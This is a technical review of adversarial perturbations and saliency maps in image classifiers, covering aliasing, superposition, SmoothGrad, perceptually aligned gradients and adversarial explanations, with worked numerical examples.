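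Alias-free layers therefore seem mainly to prevent this failure. Where FGSM training worked without them, they added less than one point on CIFAR-10 and about four on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, Grabinski and colleagues' FGSM-trained network with FLC pooling reached 38.4% accuracy under attack. An ordinary network trained on PGD attacks reached 40.4%, but its training took over three times as long. FLC pooling also helped under AutoAttack, a standard battery of several attacks. The network with FLC pooling kept 36.7% accuracy, while the ordinary network whose FGSM training had failed kept 0.0%.

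Blurring did not prevent the failure, as a network with blurred pooling fell to 1.3% accuracy under PGD. Either the small amount of aliasing that remains after blurring is enough to cause the failure, or FLC pooling helps for another reason, such as discarding more fine detail.

The perturbations also changed. AutoAttack produced fine-grained patterns against the FGSM-trained network with ordinary layers, but affected the broad structure of the image when the network had FLC pooling. However, the network with FLC pooling was also far more robust, and adversarial training alone moves perturbations towards low frequencies, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the change came from the pooling.

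### A defence that adds a grid on purpose

One defence, the Artificial Checkerboard Enhancer (ACE), strengthens the checkerboard by concentrating the input gradient on a regular grid of pixels, so that an attack puts most of its change there. The defender then shifts the image by one pixel before classifying it, which moves the change onto pixels that hardly affect the classifier's output.

A small calculation shows why a shift can weaken an attack and how an attacker can get around it. Suppose that in every block of 2 by 2 pixels, one pixel has a gradient of 100 and the other three have a gradient of 1. The most effective small L2 perturbation is proportional to the gradient. Shifting it by one pixel leaves only 2% of its effect. An attacker who knows about the shift can move the perturbation one pixel the other way beforehand and recover the whole effect.

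Choosing the shift at random from four positions helps the defender only a little. The attacker can spread the perturbation's energy equally over the four sets of pixels that might land on the grid. Each set then gets half the strength it would have if all the energy went to that set. A perturbation about twice as large therefore works whichever shift the defender picks.

ACE's robustness against an attacker who plans for the shift is therefore unproven, and stopping attacks that ignore the shift would not prove it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences published at leading conferences, even though the defenders had tried to design attacks against their own methods. This doesn't establish that ACE would fail too, but it is a good reason not to count it as robust. ACE also illustrates that an engineer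 can make a checkerboard much stronger without changing what the classifier has learned about the classes, so the pattern's strength is a poor measure of fragility.

### Is the pattern useful for telling classes apart?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks rely on patterns that predict the class but that small changes to the image can disrupt. If so, an attack would add real evidence for the wrong class in a form that people don't notice.

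*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) summarises a result in which a network trained only on attacked images, each labelled with the wrong class that the attack aimed at, learns to classify clean images correctly. For example, an attack changes a photograph of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, and the photograph is then labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. If a new network trained on such images learns to recognise ordinary cats, the perturbations must have contained something that real cats also have.

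This is good evidence that some perturbations contain useful information about the classes, but not that the checkerboard does. A network can't identify an image's class from a regular grid that is nearly the same for every image. The grid would be useful only if its strength or position differed between classes. Irregular fine texture, such as fur or grass, is much more likely to be useful, and Ortega Caro and colleagues used hidden signals to show that convolutional networks can learn from fine detail when it predicts the class.

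The explanation is even weaker for the Squiggles, because the drawings contain almost no detail that fine. It could still apply if a filter learned to detect some fine detail of a crossing. A convolutional layer uses the same filters everywhere, so that filter would also respond to a faint texture in an empty corner. The checkerboard would then work by activating a useful filter, even though the pattern itself doesn't help classify the drawings.

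The 2019 experiment could be adapted to test whether the grid carries useful information. Researchers would delete the grid's frequencies from the perturbations before training the new network. If the network still learned to recognise clean photographs equally well, the useful information was elsewhere in the perturbations. Researchers could also keep only the grid and see whether the new network learned anything.

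### Interference between features

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Take three features, A, B and C, in a layer of two neurons. The best the layer can do is to give them directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. When the network reads feature A, it gets

a − 0.5b − 0.5c

where a, b and c are the true strengths of the features. In ordinary images few features are active at once, so the error is usually small. An attacker can lower the reading for A by raising B and C slightly. An L2 attack on this reading puts a third of its energy into B and C, which have nothing to do with A.

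In August 2025, Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active in the data, since a network packs more features together when each is rarely active. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the ordinary network they examined, features interfered with each other about twice as much as in its adversarially trained counterpart.

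Researchers cannot directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. For each one, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a few features out of a long list. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, as expected if those networks had less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. These measures are indirect and do not establish how much of the fragility comes from superposition.

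Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a study that first appeared in October 2025, made more exact predictions. In their artificial task, the input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass all of it through a layer with fewer units than classes. If W is the matrix that feeds this layer and w_s and w_t are the directions in which the network reads the original and the target class, the best small L2 perturbation is

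δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula. The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.97 for six classes in a layer of two units and 0.92 for ninety classes in a layer of thirty. When the layer had as many units as classes, the network kept the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without also changing the correct answer.

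Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. They used only the output weights to predict how an attack that makes the network label a truck as a car would affect the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 with a layer of two units and 0.16 with ten. The two-unit networks were much less accurate on clean photographs, 59% compared with 89%, so they are not typical classifiers. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers measured these correlations on successful attacks, so the networks with a low correlation were fragile too, presumably for other reasons. They claim that superposition is sufficient for fragility, but not that it is necessary.

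Neither study predicts a checkerboard. Gorton and Lewis expect perturbations to look like unstructured noise, because an attack acts on many unrelated features at once. That could explain why a map has no recognisable form, but not why it repeats every two pixels or why the unrelated features should be fine-grained. In the formula of Stevinson and colleagues, interference determines the direction w_t − w_s inside the network, and the earlier layers, represented by W, turn that direction into a pattern of pixels. If those layers have uneven strides, the pattern can be a checkerboard whether or not the weakness inside the network comes from superposition.

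### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Three changes would help to separate the explanations. Researchers can delete the grid's frequencies from a finished perturbation, shift the perturbation by one pixel over an unmoved image, or change the pooling and retrain. The expected results are:

| Explanation | Delete the grid | Shift by one pixel | Change the pooling and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
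| By-product | Attack works as well | Little change | Map changes, robustness doesn't |
| Aliasing | Attack is weaker | Much weaker, and recovers after two pixels | Map changes, robustness rises |
| Useful fine detail | Attack is weaker | Little change | Clean accuracy falls if the detail is lost |
| Superposition | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Little change unless features share neurons less |

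A one-pixel shift is informative because it turns a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard into its own negative. Suppose the checkerboard holds 30% of the energy of a small L2 perturbation and the gradient describes the perturbation's effect correctly. Deleting the checkerboard leaves 70% of the rise in the loss. Shifting the perturbation by one pixel leaves only 40%, if the effect of the rest of the pattern doesn't change, because the checkerboard now lowers the loss. A two-pixel shift restores the full effect. A network that had learned a useful texture, such as fur, should be less sensitive to a one-pixel shift, because the shift doesn't change the texture.

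A perturbation with a grid that repeats every four pixels would need a shift of four pixels to regain its effect. The test should measure the loss as well as the label, because an attack that barely succeeds can fail after almost any change.

Researchers have tested changing the pooling and retraining most fully, with FLC pooling, ASAP and the anti-aliased ResNet-50, and the results support a modest role for aliasing. They have tested deleting the grid only in a rougher form. Huang and colleagues split perturbations into low and high frequencies, and Chen and colleagues swapped whole frequency bands between clean and attacked images, but a high-frequency band contains irregular grain as well as the grid. ACE relies on a one-pixel shift, but it first strengthens the grid artificially, so its results don't show how much effect an ordinary perturbation would lose when shifted.

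### Fragile networks without a checkerboard

The absence of a checkerboard doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. In a control experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba put a fixed blur in front of an ordinary network. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of five neighbours, with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. On a row that alternates between 1 and −1, the weighted sum is 1 − 4 + 6 − 4 + 1 = 0, so the network can't respond to a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard. Backpropagation passes through the same blur, so away from the borders a small L2 perturbation can't contain a checkerboard either.

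The ResNet-50 with this blur was still very fragile. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under L2 PGD rose from 8.9% to 30.5% at the weakest setting, but only from 0.3% to 4.8% at the middle one and from 0.0% to 0.1% at the strongest. On TinyImageNet, the blur did not help even at the weakest setting, where accuracy fell from 16.9% to 16.0%.

The attacker can use other patterns. Stripes that repeat every four pixels still pass through the blur at a quarter of their strength, and broad shading passes almost unchanged. Sharma and colleagues had already exploited the same gap in defended ImageNet classifiers with low-frequency attacks.

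## How does a perturbation map relate to a saliency map?

A plain gradient saliency map and a one-step L2 perturbation both show the input gradient, though the saliency map usually drops the signs and the attack rescales the gradient to fit its size limit. The two maps differ more when the attack takes many steps, uses another norm or targets a chosen class.

### The score and the decision

The match is exact only if both maps use the derivative of the same quantity. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, define the saliency map for a class c as the gradient of its score S_c, before the softmax. An attack normally uses the loss. For cross-entropy, the two gradients are related by

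∇L = −∇S_c + Σⱼ pⱼ∇Sⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. The sum is a weighted average of all the classes' gradients, so a change that raises every score equally leaves the loss as it was.

Suppose a network classifies two-pixel images as cat or dog. The gradient of the cat score is (5, 3), and the gradient of the dog score is (5, −1). The saliency map for "cat" is brightest at the first pixel, but brightening that pixel raises both scores equally, so it can't change the decision. The loss gradient is proportional to the difference between the two score gradients, (0, 4), so the L2 perturbation changes only the second pixel. A saliency map of the loss would also highlight only the second pixel.

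In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) ran into this problem when testing VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs. For almost every method they tried, the saliency map of the predicted class looked the same before and after an attack, even though the attack had changed the predicted class. They argue that the scores of different classes can depend on the same pixels, while the decision depends on the difference between the scores. When they normalised the maps of two classes and subtracted one from the other, the resulting map did change after an attack. In one example, the highlighted region moved from a vulture's head to its wings after the attack changed VGG-16's prediction to "kite".

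The attacker's other choices make the perturbation map differ further from the saliency map. The norm evens out or concentrates the gradient, as described earlier. A targeted attack follows the gradient towards its chosen class, so a single photograph has a different perturbation map for every wrong class. An L2 attack with many steps adds up gradients from a series of images, most of them already perturbed. The saliency map measures how sensitive the output is at one image, whereas a successful perturbation is a specific change that flips the decision.

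### A flat gradient next to a boundary

A pixel can have no gradient and still decide the class. Take a network that answers "crossing" when the following margin is positive, where x is the brightness of one pixel:

M(x) = min(1, 20x) − 0.5

A single ReLU unit can produce this plateau. The table gives the margin and its gradient at four brightness values:

| Brightness x | Margin | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
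| 0.060 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.040 | 0.3 | 20 |
| 0.025 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.020 | −0.1 | 20 |

If the pixel starts at 0.06, the saliency map is blank, yet the boundary is only 0.035 away. FGSM fails because the gradient is zero at that point. PGD with a limit of 0.04 and a random start begins somewhere between 0.02 and 0.10. In three cases out of eight, it starts below 0.05, where the gradient is nonzero, and follows the gradient across the boundary.

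Smilkov and colleagues call this saturation and list several methods that address it, including DeepLift and integrated gradients, which estimate the effect of a larger change in a pixel. In the example, darkening the pixel from 0.06 to 0 lowers the margin by 1, so a method that compares the image with a black image would give this pixel a large value.

A very confident softmax also shrinks the loss gradient, but this does less harm. With two classes, the gradient's direction stays the same, and an L2 attack rescales its magnitude.

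A saliency map can also show a pixel as very sensitive when it has almost no influence on the decision. For example, adding the ripple 0.001 · sin(10,000x) to a score, where x is the pixel's value, changes the score by at most 0.001 but changes its gradient by up to 10.

### Averaging the gradient over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that rapid fluctuations of this kind caused much of the grain in saliency maps. They moved a photograph along a tiny random step, too small to see and too small to change the predicted class, and the derivatives for a single pixel still varied strongly. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

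M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S_c(x + ξₖ)

Each ξₖ is a separate sample of Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range gave the clearest maps, and averaging more than 50 copies made little further visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, the averaged maps consistently looked more coherent than plain gradients, but they were judged by eye because the correct map is unknown.

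SmoothGrad corrects the errors in both examples above. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cancels the ripple completely. It also moves the saturated pixel onto the slope in 46% of the copies, which raises the pixel's average gradient from 0 to 9.2. However, in more than half of those copies the pixel is darker than black, which is impossible in a real image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range values.

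As with the summed perturbations described earlier, averaging doesn't remove a grid that all the copies share. This may be partly why Muzellec and colleagues could still improve SmoothGrad maps by filtering out high frequencies.

Averaging gradients, as SmoothGrad does, gives the gradient of the averaged score. A SmoothGrad map is therefore, up to sign and scale, a one-step L2 perturbation against a smoothed score similar to the one used in randomized smoothing. The network keeps the same decision boundary and weaknesses, so a clean SmoothGrad map is not evidence of robustness.

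Noise training, by contrast, changes the weights. Smilkov and colleagues tried both methods on handwritten digits and on ImageNet. Noise training alone made the maps sharper, and combining it with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps.

### When the maps begin to look like objects

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues reported that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with features that people can see, while those of networks with standard training look like noise when plotted as images. They argue that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, which brings its features closer to human vision.

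Their mathematical model of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness also suggests why the maps differ. An image has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each a noisy value that leans only slightly towards the label. With 1,600 weak features that have an average of 0.1 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1, two possible classifiers compare as follows:

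| | Average of the weak features | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.997% | 95% |
| Accuracy under an L∞ attack of 0.2 | 0.003% | 95% |
| Where the gradient is nonzero | 1,600 weak features | 1 strong feature |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that standard training of a linear classifier leads to accuracies like those in the first column, and adversarial training to accuracies like those in the second. The first classifier relies on many faint cues, so its saliency map is accurate even though it is spread out and featureless.

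A stricter test is to follow the gradient for many steps and see whether the target class appears in the image. If people can see it, the network has perceptually aligned gradients. Other researchers had shown this for adversarially trained networks. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested whether it also happens with randomized smoothing.

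They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5. They ran PGD for 300 steps to raise the target class's score, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. The L2 limit of 40 allows a typical change of 0.10 per value on a 224 by 224 colour image, or about 26 brightness steps, so these perturbations are meant to be visible. As controls, they used the same limit and number of steps to attack a network with standard training and an adversarially trained one.

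The standard network's images became grainy, while those of the smoothed and adversarially trained networks took on visible features of the target class. At a noise level of σ = 1, the attack tended to produce a single object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object over the image. Images generated from random starting points often lacked overall coherence. For example, one solar dish was made of several overlapping dishes.

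This experiment does not show whether noise training alone is enough, because the smoothed network differed from the standard one in two ways. Other researchers had trained it on noisy images, and Kaur and colleagues averaged its gradient over noise during the attack. They did not attack the noise-trained network without noise. In the closest test, they used one noisy copy per step instead of 20, which gave slightly less developed images (a terrier had fewer ears). But that attack still averaged over many copies, because it used fresh noise at each of 300 steps. They did establish that adversarial training isn't necessary. A smoothed network with adversarial training produced pictures of similar quality.

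*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* provides better evidence about noise training. During training, the method it calls randomized smoothing is the same as noise training. The researchers compared the input gradients of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The diffusion model let them estimate which change would make an image more typical of the data. They measured the resemblance with LPIPS, a score based on how similarly AlexNet responds to two images.

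As the training noise increased, the gradients resembled the diffusion model's direction more closely, up to a moderate noise level, and then less closely. Gradient penalties and L2 adversarial training produced the same pattern. Up to the peak, the networks mainly lost sensitivity to off-manifold changes. Beyond it, they also lost sensitivity to changes along the manifold, and their accuracy dropped steeply. Noise training alone can therefore align the gradients by this measure, at least on small photographs, although the study didn't repeat Kaur's test of growing a target object.

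Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that the connection also holds in reverse, since training networks directly to have aligned gradients made them considerably more robust to attack.

Most of this research relies on looking at pictures. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about robust networks matching human vision rest mainly on visualisations, and that a proper test would need a precise definition of that match. LPIPS makes the comparison repeatable, but it replaces the human viewer with another neural network.

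### Why L∞ training makes the maps sparse

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for one part of the effect, the concentration of most of the gradient in a few pixels. Lunk and colleagues write adversarial training as the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how far the output can move in the harmful direction within the attack's limit ε. As ε shrinks, the penalty for L∞ attacks approaches ε times the average L1 norm of the input gradient, similar to the penalty Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found for FGSM training.

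An L1 penalty favours sparse gradients. Suppose a feature has strength 2 at one pixel and strength 1 at the next, and the classifier needs weights a and b with 2a + b = 2 to detect it. The weights (1, 0) have the smallest L1 norm, 1, and use only the stronger pixel. The weights (0.8, 0.4) have the smallest L2 norm, 0.89, and use both.

The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks that separate two classes. It applies in the limit where the number of training examples and the number of neurons grow without bound, while ε and the weight decay shrink together at set rates. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible loss, training then selects one that minimises the average L1 norm of its gradient plus a measure of its complexity. The penalty matches ordinary adversarial training exactly only for certain losses, which don't include cross-entropy.

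The theorem also assumes that every image in the region it considers can occur in the data, and this assumption matters more for perturbation maps. It rules out off-manifold images, so the theorem can't explain how a network treats a texture that never appears in its training set.

Lunk and colleagues tested the prediction on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and on ready-made ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the L1 norm of the gradients and increased the share of values close to zero, even at small limits that hardly affected clean accuracy. Very few values were exactly zero. A uniformly weaker gradient would also have more values near zero, so they added a measure that ignores overall strength, the Hoyer sparsity:

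H = (√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Here d is the number of values in the gradient g. H is 0 if all the values have the same magnitude and 1 if only one of them is nonzero. H rose as the L∞ limit used in training increased. With L2 adversarial training, H stayed about the same or fell slightly, as the theory predicts.

The effect was modest in the kind of network the theorem covers. In two-layer networks that classify images as frogs or ships, H rose from 0.12 with standard training to 0.20 with adversarial training. Pure Gaussian noise also has an H of about 0.20, so a gradient with that value is not strongly sparse.

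Sparsity also doesn't explain why the maps resemble objects. The L2-trained networks in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* had aligned gradients, although L2 training does not make gradients sparser. There is also no reason to expect sparse maps from noise training, which to first order penalises the squared L2 norm of the gradient.

### Can a readable gradient mislead?

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) argue in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of a class score need not describe the network's decision at all. A saliency map may therefore look like the object even if the network didn't use the object. Adding the same function g(x) to every class score adds ∇g to every saliency map but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax cancels g. In the cat and dog example, a g with gradient (0, 100)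 changes the cat map from (5, 3) to (5, 103). An engineer could make the map show almost anything by choosing g.

This shift does not affect the loss gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret's separate argument against it is that a fine ripple like the one above changes the gradient greatly but barely changes the loss.

If the gradient of a score can be arbitrary, its readability in real networks needs an explanation. They propose that a class score also works as a rough estimate of how likely an image is within that class. The gradient then points towards more typical images of the class, and would look like the object for that reason. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with score matching, which pushes the gradient towards that of the true likelihood, and another with a penalty that does the reverse. They then followed each network's gradient to generate images, and had an independent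 network classify them:

| Training | Accuracy on real photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Reverse of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The last network classified photographs better than the score-matched one, yet its gradients were the noisiest. Gradient readability therefore varies a great deal between networks of similar accuracy. This is good evidence that readability reflects something other than how well a network tells classes apart, but it doesn't establish that readability reflects a likelihood. The gradient penalty gave the best images even though it wasn't designed to increase likelihood.

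*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, which Srinivas wrote with two other researchers, gives a partial reply. It considers the best possible classifier for a task in which the background is independent of the class. The gradient of that classifier's log-probability is

∇log p(c|x) = ∇log p(x|c) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j)

The background contributes the same amount to every ∇log p(x|j), and the probabilities add up to 1, so its contribution cancels. The gradient is therefore nonzero only on the parts of the image that distinguish the classes. If robust training brings a network closer to this ideal, its maps are readable because the network has stopped responding to irrelevant changes.

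Researchers tested this against the network's behaviour by placing a letter A above or below a handwritten digit and adding noise to either the letter or the digit. Noise on the letter affected a standard network less than noise on the digit did. The difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network, which had readable gradients and was in fact insensitive to the letter.

The alignment measurements are a weaker reply. The researchers used gradients of class scores, and for the main CIFAR-10 results they added up the gradients of all ten classes. A function shared by all the scores would count ten times in that sum, so Srinivas and Fleuret's likelihood explanation also predicts a close match with the diffusion model. The researchers acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training produces off-manifold robustness. They also point out that with many varied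 classes, the background may help identify the class, and then even the ideal gradient would not single out the object.

A structured map can also appear for a class that is not in the picture. Lunk and colleagues computed the gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. The adversarially trained networks again gave sparser and more structured maps than the standard network. Visible structure in a single map is therefore poor evidence that the highlighted pixels support the named class.

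Depending on the attack, perturbation maps can avoid part of this problem. Kaur's attack raised the target's score alone, so a shared function could in principle have shaped the images it produced. Such a function doesn't affect an attack on the loss, and steps much longer than a ripple mostly average the ripple out. If the finished perturbation changes the predicted class, the network does respond to that combination of pixel changes, even if nobody can recognise anything in the map.

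## How are these maps used to find what a decision depends on, and how can the finding be checked?

A successful attack proves that a network responds to a certain combination of pixel changes, but not that its ordinary decisions depend on those pixels, because an attack on a standard network can work through faint texture almost anywhere in the frame. Researchers have tried to find the pixels those decisions do depend on by attacking more robust networks, restricting the attack, or measuring its effect inside the network. All these methods can produce pictures that are convincing but wrong, so tests in which the researcher already knows the answer matter more than the pictures.

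### Attacking a network made robust for the purpose

An adversarial explanation is an attack on a robust network, strong enough for people to see what it changes. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, first trained the network with a penalty on its gradients:

(ψ / KN) · Σₖ Σⱼ (∂yₖ/∂xⱼ)²

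Here yₖ is a class score, xⱼ is one of the N pixel values, and ψ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalizing all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 1,000 extra backward passes per image, so each training step penalizes K classes chosen at random.

The attack then changes the image to push it towards a chosen class until the perturbation exceeds a preset size, shrinks the perturbation to just below that size, and repeats. In one example, the root-mean-square change was 0.075, or about 19 brightness steps out of 255. This is 30 times the typical change per pixel in the attacks on the Squiggles drawings.

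That example started from a photograph of a sandwich. Pushing it towards "donut" added a hole where the bun had a wrinkle. Pushing it away from "sandwich" smoothed the bun's texture and rounded its outline, while pushing it further towards "sandwich" exposed some filling. An attack this large can add evidence for almost any class, and it added legs to the sandwich when the target was "horse". The changes made by pushing away from or towards "sandwich" are therefore the most relevant to the original decision.

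Woods and colleagues also compared adversarial perturbations with two common explanation methods, Grad-CAM and LIME, on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM is a gradient-based form of the class activation map. LIME covers parts of the image, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The network, which had standard training, found 66% of lung nodules when allowed five false alarms per X-ray. On one X-ray, Grad-CAM highlighted the edges of a nodule, but the adversarial perturbation overlapped with neither the Grad-CAM map nor the LIME map. Woods and colleagues concluded that the two methods don't reliably show what drives the network's output.

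This conclusion is too strong, since a tiny attack may exploit a weakness unrelated to how the network usually finds nodules. The Grad-CAM map and the perturbation could both be accurate while showing different things.

A more basic difficulty is that the robust network is a different network from the original. On CIFAR-10, the new training made a ResNet-44 about 15 times as robust, measured by the area between its accuracy curve under increasingly strong attacks and the accuracy of a naive guess. However, its accuracy on clean photographs was 68.4%, compared with 92.2% after standard training. An adversarial explanation is therefore useful mainly when people will use the robust network itself.

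### Keeping the inner features in place

Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, left the network unchanged and restricted the attack instead. They suspected that ordinary attacks find small changes that grow as they pass through the layers. Their attack therefore minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ_l ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

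M is the original class's score minus the highest other score, and T is a negative target, usually −2, so the first term pushes the image across the decision boundary. C_l is the output of layer l. The middle term keeps these layer outputs close to their original values, within the "perceptual ball" of the paper's title, and the last term limits the change to the pixels.

A two-pixel example shows how this can move a perturbation onto the object. Suppose each pixel affects its own inner feature, which changes by a per unit of brightness. To first order, the best change at a pixel with gradient g is proportional to g/(λ + λ′a²). With the values λ = 1 and λ′ = 10,000 that Elliott and colleagues used on ImageNet, this gives:

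| | Background pixel | Object pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | 8 | 5 |
| Change in the inner feature, a | 4 | 1 |
| Share of energy, ordinary L2 attack | 72% | 28% |
| Share of energy, with the inner-feature term | 1% | 99% |

The background pixel has the larger effect on the decision, but changing it also disturbs the inner features more, so the restricted attack leaves it almost unchanged.

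Elliott and colleagues turned the perturbations into saliency maps by squaring the changes and, for most tests, blurring the result. They scored the maps in four ways. For localization, they drew a box around the largest bright area and checked whether the box matched the annotated object. The deletion and insertion tests resembled FORGrad's scoring, but gave separate scores for greying out pixels and for restoring them to a blurred copy. The pointing game checked whether the brightest point lay on the object.

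| Test | Without the inner-feature term | With it | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization error (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Insertion, blurred map (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |

The inner-feature term improved results in every test, but other methods did better in two of them. The localization margins are small. Elliott and colleagues also chose which layers to penalize using 1,000 images that were apparently among the 2,000 in the final test.

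Localization and the pointing game measure whether a map matches the object, but the network may not be using the object. Some maps highlighted children near a tricycle, people in front of an alp, and a person's legs behind a lawnmower. These count as errors, yet the network may have learned to associate tricycles with children. Deletion and insertion are more relevant here because they measure the network's response.

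As with group-sparse attacks, the penalty produces part of the pattern. It steers the attack away from directions in which small changes grow quickly, so the map is a poor guide to the weaknesses an unrestricted attacker would exploit.

### Following an attack across the feature grid

Another option is to run an ordinary attack and watch what it does inside the network. Many classifiers end with global average pooling, which averages the features over a coarse grid, followed by a linear layer that computes the class scores. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applies this last layer to each grid cell before the averaging. Because the layer is linear, the image's scores z are exactly the average of the cells' scores:

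z = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ

For a ResNet-50 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid has 7 by 7 cells, so N is 49.

Karjauv used this method to follow a 20-step PGD attack with the target class "sombrero". As the attack progressed, cells switched to "sombrero" until the evidence for it outweighed the remaining evidence for the correct class. This is one illustrated attack, so it demonstrates the method but can't establish how attacks usually spread.

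Counting the switched cells can be misleading. Suppose the correct class leads the target class by 2 points in each of the 49 cells, for a total of 98. An attack that gives the target 10 extra points in each of ten cells adds 100 points and changes the image's class, although 39 cells still favour the correct one. Another attack that gives the target 2.1 extra points in each of 40 cells switches all 40 but adds only 84 points, so the image keeps its class. A map of how much the lead changed in each cell would be more informative, because those changes add up exactly to the change in the image's total lead.

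The position of a switched cell also doesn't show exactly which pixels changed. In a convolutional network, neighbouring cells receive information from overlapping parts of the image, and in a transformer each cell can receive it from the whole image. For two networks with transformer layers, Karjauv found the object's class in at least one background cell in about 90% of ImageNet photographs. With the object covered, this fell to 36–38%, so much of the apparent background evidence had come from the object.

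For some classes, covering the annotated object did not remove the evidence in the background. The same two networks still found "basketball" in the background of 96% to 98% of that class's photographs, often where there were players or a court. This is good evidence that the networks use the surroundings to recognise basketballs.

Covering an object can also create false evidence. In one photograph of a garden spider, a ResNet-50 classified parts of the web as "spider web", but some of them switched to "garden spider" when a mask covered the animal. Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider, and those parts went back to "spider web". Masking the now empty spot made some of them switch again, so the mask itself had caused the change, at least in this photograph.

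### Directions that change the probabilities

Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, look for the image changes that have the largest effect on all the predicted probabilities together. They use the Fisher information matrix,

F = Σ_c p_c g_c g_cᵀ

where p_c is the probability of class c and g_c is the gradient of its logarithm. For a small perturbation δ, the probabilities change by about ½ δᵀFδ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Among L2 perturbations of equal size, those along the matrix's leading eigenvector have the largest effect.

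For a grey image of 256 by 256 pixels, F has more than four billion entries. Sengupta and Anastasio avoid computing it by using a much smaller matrix of dot products between the class gradients, with one row and one column per class. They then project the image onto the leading directions to produce a map.

With two classes, the method reduces to something familiar. If s is the difference between the class scores, then

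F = p₁p₂ ∇s ∇sᵀ

and the only sensitive direction is ∇s. In the earlier cat and dog example, the map highlights only the second pixel. Apart from its sign and scale, it is the same as a small L2 perturbation, so a function added to both scores can't distort it. With more classes, there can be several sensitive directions.

In a test with a known answer, Sengupta and Anastasio added faint blobs to the white matter in brain scans and trained a small network to detect them. In the examples they show, the map was concentrated near the blob, but they don't report how often this happened.

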